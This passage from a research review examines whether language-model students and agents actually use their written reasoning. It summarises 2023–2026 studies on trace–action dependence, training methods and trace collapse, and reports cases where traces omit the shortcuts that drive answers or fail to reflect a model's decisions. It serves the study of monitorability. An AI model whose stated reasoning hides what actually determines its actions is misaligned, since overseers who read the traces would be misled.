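The models could usually have chosen the same tool without writing anything. They only had to pick from a fixed list, which may have made the right tool obvious. The figures for searches could also understate meaningful changes. Datta and colleagues counted two queries as the same if a language model represented them similarly enough, so a search for Apple's price in 2010 might count as the same as one for its price in 2020.

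An agent's action can follow its written reasoning even when the agent doesn't need that reasoning to act. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows this with agents that had to decide whether to move a file, in pairs of situations where the file was unlocked in one and locked in the other. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked file, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104 pairs.

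In a harder version, the record of earlier events showed that the lock had changed, and the agent had to work out the lock's current state. Given the wrong reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the record altered the model's decision in at most two pairs. The reasoning therefore determined the action almost completely, even when the record contradicted it. If a distilled student behaved like this, one misread search result in its reasoning could outweigh the correct result just above it.

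*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that when agents reasoned about moving through a simulated grid, their preferred action usually settled well before the trace ended. In the same experiment, editing the text strongly changed that preference, while editing an internal representation linked to decisiveness had much less effect. The early sentences of a trace can fix the decision, so that later ones no longer change it.

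Training can make an agent less likely to follow a bad thought. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), models chose between two actions in 400 situations from ALFWorld. When the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, the original model followed it 81.75% of the time and the trained model 28.25%. The trained model's accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% when it had to choose without writing a reason, so its own reasoning made some difference, but it still chose correctly in most situations. When a model resists bad arguments more often, its written argument also predicts its action less well.

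The link between written reasoning and action was even weaker in a robot policy called DeepThinkVLA. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reversed the action stated in the policy's reasoning, for example from "grasp" to "release". The robot's approach to the object changed by an average of 0.1 millimetres, and its gripper commands differed from the originals in 18.8% of the edited segments. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish had a larger effect on both measures, so the policy responded more to unusual text than to the action stated in the text.

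Tool results don't always determine answers either. *ToolGate* (2026) compared the answers that Qwen3-VL-30B, a vision-language model, gave immediately before and after each tool call. Most calls left the answer unchanged, and the rest were about as likely to harm it as to help. When the model was already right and the tool returned something wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases. Keeping the original answer was the better choice in all 309, but a student model that kept its answer as readily when the tool was right would gain little from the tool.

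## Training methods meant to make the answer depend on the trace

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a student to predict a trace and an answer, but not to derive the answer from the trace. Several methods try to make the answer depend more on the trace by changing the training examples, the loss or the reward. Their developers usually report that faithfulness improved, but they mean different things by it. Some check whether the trace helps an observer guess the answer, and some check how closely it resembles the teacher's text. Others alter the trace to see whether the answer changes, which is the only one of the three checks that directly tests whether the student uses what it wrote.

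### Training on two answers to one question

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to fix both the teacher's traces and the way the student uses them. They had found that, of 100 GPT-3 traces, 42% gave no information beyond the question and 37% didn't justify the answer.

Their teacher, a 20-billion-parameter model called GPT-NeoX, is given the correct answer $a^*$ and writes a trace for it. At each position it picks the token $t$ with the highest value of

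$$\log P(t\mid q,a^*,t_{<i})+\log\frac{P(t\mid q,a^*,t_{<i})}{P(t\mid q,a',t_{<i})}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $t_{<i}$ is the trace so far, and $a'$ is a wrong answer or an empty string. The second term favours tokens that the correct answer makes more likely. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 with either answer, and another has 0.3 with the correct answer and 0.05 with the wrong one. The first scores −0.92 and the second 0.59, so the teacher generates the second.

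When asked why someone with back pain wouldn't enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher without the new rule wrote that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. With the rule and a wrong answer as the contrast, it wrote that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain couldn't pick strawberries. Human annotators judged that 63% of these new traces supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones, though the annotators agreed only moderately.

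All these traces are answer-conditioned, and the added term rewards the dependence on the answer that Peng and colleagues later tried to reduce. A trace can therefore support its answer better without showing how that answer could be found.

The change to the student's training is more relevant to faithfulness. The teacher also writes a trace $r'$ that argues for a wrong answer $a'$, and the student minimises

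$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\log P(t_i\mid q,t_{<i})\;-\sum_{t_i\in a'}\log P(t_i\mid q,r',t_{<i}).$$

The first sum is the usual loss on a good trace and the correct answer. The second covers only the wrong answer, so the student learns to follow the misleading trace but not to write it. In the stock example, the student would also train on the question with a trace that puts the 2020 price at 50 dollars, followed by the answer 500, and it can't predict both answers well if it ignores the trace.

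A keyword marks each kind of example, so on a yes-or-no question, a student that knows the right answer could give the opposite whenever it sees the keyword for misleading traces, without using the trace. With five options this no longer works, because the student would have to guess among four wrong answers, at an average loss of at least $\ln 4\approx1.39$.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. In the first, a separate model predicts the student's answer with and without the trace, and the score is the difference in its accuracy:

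$$\text{Acc}(q,r\rightarrow \hat a)-\text{Acc}(q\rightarrow \hat a).$$

After the new training, students with 3 billion parameters generally scored higher on agreement between trace and answer across four question-answering tests, with similar accuracy. But a high score doesn't show that the answer depends on the trace, because a student could reach an answer first and then write a trace that reveals it.

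For the other measure, a causal test, the researchers randomly replaced half the tokens in each student's traces and measured how far accuracy fell. A student trained on human-written explanations lost as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so it was largely ignoring its trace. Students trained on misleading traces lost more accuracy, including on a true-or-false test where the keyword could have given the answer away. Better traces also improved their answers more. Some of the sensitivity may be a reaction to how unusual the text becomes with random tokens, but the two results together are good evidence that these students relied more on their traces.

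Larger students answered more questions correctly but scored lower on the first measure. This fits the argument from the loss, since a student with more knowledge needs its trace less. A student that reliably follows misleading text will also follow mistakes in its own trace, which a user may not want.

### Separate losses for thoughts and actions

SCOTT's students answered from text alone. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, worked with recorded agent runs. Software labels each token of a run as part of a thought, an action or an observation, and the loss is

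$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_r\sum_t m_r(t)\,D_t+\lambda_a\sum_t m_a(t)\,D_t,\qquad D_t=\sum_v p_T(v\mid x_{<t})\log\frac{p_T(v\mid x_{<t})}{p_S(v\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The mask $m_r(t)$ is 1 for thought tokens and 0 elsewhere, and $m_a(t)$ does the same for action tokens. Both masks are 0 for observations, so observations don't count toward the loss. $D_t$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives them 0.5 each, $D_t$ is about 0.19.

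The researchers set both weights to 1, so the formula scores all thought and action tokens alike, as an ordinary loss with observation masking would. They argue that their method still differs because a separate output layer ranks only the valid actions. That may help the student learn rare actions, but neither term ties an action to the thought before it. The student predicts the action from the whole run so far, and it can ignore the thought if the task and the observations are enough to predict the action.

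A 340-million-parameter student completed 56.3% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 52.1% for the best baseline. It is hard to tell how much the loss on thoughts contributed, because the paper reports 49.5% in one comparison and 52.7% in another for a student trained only on actions, apparently with the same setup.

Liu and colleagues also report that the students reproduced the teacher's reasoning more faithfully. The share of the teacher's reasoning tokens that also appear in the student's rose from 68.1% to 71.5% in the same comparison. If the teacher writes "100 dollars bought 10 shares" and the student writes "100 dollars bought 5 shares", four of the five words match even though the number of shares differs. This measures imitation, and even a perfect score wouldn't show that the student used its reasoning to reach its answer.

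The appendix does include such a check, with eight examples, each paired with an altered version. The action changes in six. Liu and colleagues conclude that altered steps often change the student's action, but they give no rate over a larger sample and don't say how they chose the examples. Several alterations change the problem instead of the student's reasoning. One changes the equation 2x + 3 = 7 to 2x + 5 = 7, and the answer changes from 2 to 1, as it should whether or not the student uses its own steps. Another changes the calendar to show Wednesday as booked.

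In one of the six, the success is actually a fallacy. The rule is that the switch is down if the light is off, but the student infers that the switch is up because the light is on, which doesn't follow. A convincing test would keep the task and the observations fixed, change only the thought, and compare the results with those of a student trained the ordinary way.

### Rewarding steps whose removal changes the answer

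Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, propose to measure dependence on individual steps and then reward it. They remove one sentence of a trace at a time, show the model the question and the remaining sentences, and ask for the answer. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that recover the answer when shown alone with the question. The combined score is

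$$\text{SLRC}=\text{necessity}\times(1-\text{sufficiency}).$$

If removing two of six sentences changes the answer and one sentence alone recovers it, the score is $0.33\times0.83\approx0.28$. The test works on closed models because it needs no access to a model's internals, and it costs one or two dollars per model and task.

Basu and Chakraborty applied it to 16 large models. The table gives percentages for eight of them on GSM8K and on film reviews that are either positive or negative.

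| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 68.0 | 88.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
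| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

The paper concludes that most models write decorative steps and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the answer depend on the steps. Its comparison of models doesn't support the claim about reinforcement learning. The two DeepSeek models in the table are students that DeepSeek trained only by fine-tuning on R1's outputs. The paper lists Grok-4 as not trained by reinforcement learning because of how it behaves, but the comparison was supposed to explain that behaviour. It puts Nemotron-Ultra in the same group, although that model has a necessity of 88.7% on GSM8K.

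The highest scores are also suspicious. Guessing between two labels should be right about half the time, but o4-mini recovered the right label from a single sentence and the full review in only 1.6% of cases. A capable model wouldn't fall that far below chance by misreading film reviews. Most likely, the software often found no answer it could recognise and counted that as a changed answer. This would also explain why 91% of o4-mini's answers were counted as changed when the sentences were shuffled.

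Low necessity is also ambiguous, because a model that still has the question can often reach the answer without one sentence of the trace. A trace might calculate the stock's value once from the number of shares and again by noting that the price rose sevenfold. Removing any one step leaves the other calculation intact, so necessity would be zero even if the model used both. Two complete routes are therefore enough to explain GPT-5.4's score of 0.1%, although Basu and Chakraborty reply that it would require about a thousand.

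CoSR, a proposed remedy, drops a random reasoning step during reinforcement learning and rewards the model if its answer changes. A second version adds a safety condition that the average KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities with and without the step must stay above −0.05. KL divergence can't be negative, so the condition always holds.

The researchers tried the remedy on R1's smallest distilled student, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using 200 GSM8K problems. The average reward was −0.129, compared with −0.343 for training on correct answers alone. They didn't measure necessity afterwards, and they acknowledge that larger tests should. The only figure on necessity is discouraging, since removing a step hardly affected the answer during training (the difference in the safety condition stayed at about 0.0000035).

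The reward could also discourage a student from checking its result with a second calculation, because the student could then still reach its answer with a step removed, and would lose reward for it. It would instead favor a student that failed whenever a sentence was missing.

Other methods reward traces for being informative. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* rewards traces that help a second model predict how the first would answer if the question changed. With planted cues, such as a user's opinion, the accuracy of a monitor reading the traces rose by 35 points. With ordinary changes to the question, prediction improved by only 2 points. The 35-point gain didn't extend to cues against an answer, so the models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence. Accurate predictions also don't show that the trace produced the answer.

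*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers often made the traces of vision-language models less consistent with their answers. Rewarding a correct answer only when the trace supported it helped preserve consistency, but training could then collapse onto shortcuts. AgentArk's reward for individual steps has a similar limit, since a step can earn a high score without affecting the answer.

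*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changes the structure of training rather than the reward, so that the information that determines the answer has to pass through the trace. This targets the answer's dependence on the trace more directly than rewarding convincing text does. According to the paper, these changes made shortcuts more visible in the trace, whereas standard reinforcement learning could raise the reward while leaving shortcuts largely unmentioned.

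### Recovering from wrong steps through reinforcement learning

Many developers fine-tune a student on traces, then apply reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, asked what happens if the traces are wrong. They took correct GSM8K solutions and used software to insert one of six kinds of error, such as a wrong operation, a missing step or a random number.

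In one problem, 12 students have brown eyes and make up two thirds of a class, so the class has 12 × 3 / 2 = 18 students. An altered trace multiplies by 2 instead of dividing and gets 72. The software carried each error through the later steps. The researchers also varied whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong, where the error occurred, and what share of the training set contained errors.

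With the uncorrupted set this made 361 versions, and they trained a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on each. A problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is right:

| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K traces | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All traces corrupted, average | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight very short traces with wrong sums | – | 69.3% |

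The reinforcement learning used correct GSM8K answers in every case. After fine-tuning alone, accuracy with the worst corrupted version was 43.6 points lower than with the uncorrupted one. After reinforcement learning, the largest gap was 1.8 points. Across all versions, accuracy after fine-tuning was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after reinforcement learning.

The last row is the most surprising, because each of its eight traces contains one line of false arithmetic, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a solution, and that the model finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning. Part of that form is the format of the final answer. The grader accepted only answers after a particular marker, and the model that skipped fine-tuning wrote badly formatted text, so its 35% probably understates how many problems it could solve.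 The 69.3% may also be partly due to chance, because eight traces with correct sums led to only 60.9%. But nearly all the other versions trained on short traces scored higher than every version trained on full solutions.

The recovery was in the rate of correct final answers. Misra and colleagues didn't check whether the steps became correct or whether the model used them. Both are plausible, since a small model probably needs some written arithmetic to solve these problems, but Puduppully and colleagues' experiment shows that correct answers can follow invalid traces. Basu and Chakraborty also cite work by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning of this kind lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

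Misra and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to filter traces so strictly if reinforcement learning follows. That is reasonable for a developer who cares only about answers to problems like these, but someone who reads the traces or trains another model on them would need to know how reinforcement learning affected the steps.

### Losing the trace in later fine-tuning

A student can also stop writing its trace. Reasoning models usually put their trace in a marked block before the response, and most datasets companies use to adapt a model lack one. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on about 2,700 chemistry questions whose responses contained a short explanation and an answer. They counted how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty block.

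The usual format for data without traces either omits the reasoning block or leaves it empty. If the loss covers an empty block, training directly rewards the model for writing nothing in it. Masking avoids this by keeping the empty block in the text but excluding it from the loss, as observation masking does with observations. The researchers also tried having GPT-5-mini write the missing traces. These traces are answer-conditioned because GPT-5-mini saw each answer first.

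The table gives accuracy and then the share of responses with a valid trace, both in percent, for two of the models. Llama-R1-8B is one of the models distilled from R1.

| Model and training | Chemistry | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 28.9 / 73.0 | 95.3 / 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, usual format | 54.1 / 0.0 | 79.5 / 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, empty block masked | 42.8 / 81.4 | 96.5 / 99.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, teacher's traces | 50.8 / 99.2 | 96.7 / 99.6 |
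| Llama-R1-8B, before | 32.4 / 57.4 | 85.9 / 93.8 |
| Llama-R1-8B, usual format | 54.5 / 0.2 | 69.9 / 58.6 |
| Llama-R1-8B, empty block masked | 41.8 / 61.7 | 71.7 / 100.0 |
| Llama-R1-8B, teacher's traces | 55.3 / 98.2 | 68.4 / 100.0 |

In the usual format, both models almost stopped writing traces for chemistry questions while their accuracy rose by more than 20 points, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the loss. Masking kept most of the traces, but chemistry accuracy rose less. It didn't restore Llama-R1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, and in a third model, Olmo-3-7B, many traces still broke off early. Training Olmo on the teacher's traces was even worse, and only 21.9% of its GSM8K responses had a valid trace.

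The results also show that some answers depended little on the reasoning block. In the usual format, 21.7% of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses had an empty block and 18.2% had an unfinished one. If none of the unfinished responses counted as correct, about 93% of those with an empty block must have been correct, and the drop in accuracy would come mainly from traces that never ended. These models could still write an explanation in the response itself, so an empty block doesn't mean they answered without writing any steps.

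Twist and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade 100 surviving GSM8K traces from Qwen3-8B before and after training. It rated 94% correct before training and 92% after. They note that this doesn't show that the traces caused the answers. Masking keeps a trace available for people to read and test, which is necessary for faithfulness but isn't evidence of it.

### Having a program execute the written plan

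All these methods try to make the student rely on its text, and researchers then have to test whether it does. A developer can avoid part of the problem by having software compute the answer from what the student wrote. If $c$ is the student's program and $E$ is the interpreter that runs it, the answer is

$$y=E(c).$$

For the stock question, changing 70 to 50 in the code 100 / 10 * 70 changes the answer from 700 to 500 every time. The code's effect on the answer doesn't depend on training or on the student's size. Kang and colleagues' agents can work this way when they submit a computed value. Mangannavar and colleagues' system also works this way, using a planner to search for a solution to a formally stated problem.

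The guarantee holds only if the program's output goes straight to the user. Kang and colleagues' student model that calculated arcsin(−1/2) got the right decimal from its code but then converted it incorrectly in text. A student that has memorised an answer, such as 700, can also write code that just prints that number. A developer could catch some of these cases by changing the inputs and running the program again.

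Execution also works only for steps that software can run. An interpreter can't execute a diagnosis or a judgement about which source to trust, so SCOTT's kind of training may be the better option for such questions, even though its effect is only partial.

Even if the program fully determines the answer, that doesn't explain why the student wrote that program. The interpreter runs only the code and ignores the thought written before it. A student might write that it needs the value of the investment, then submit a program that subtracts the original 100 dollars, and the system would return 600. The choice of program may also come before the reasoning that seems to justify it, since the models that Datta and colleagues tested had usually settled on a tool before writing a sentence.
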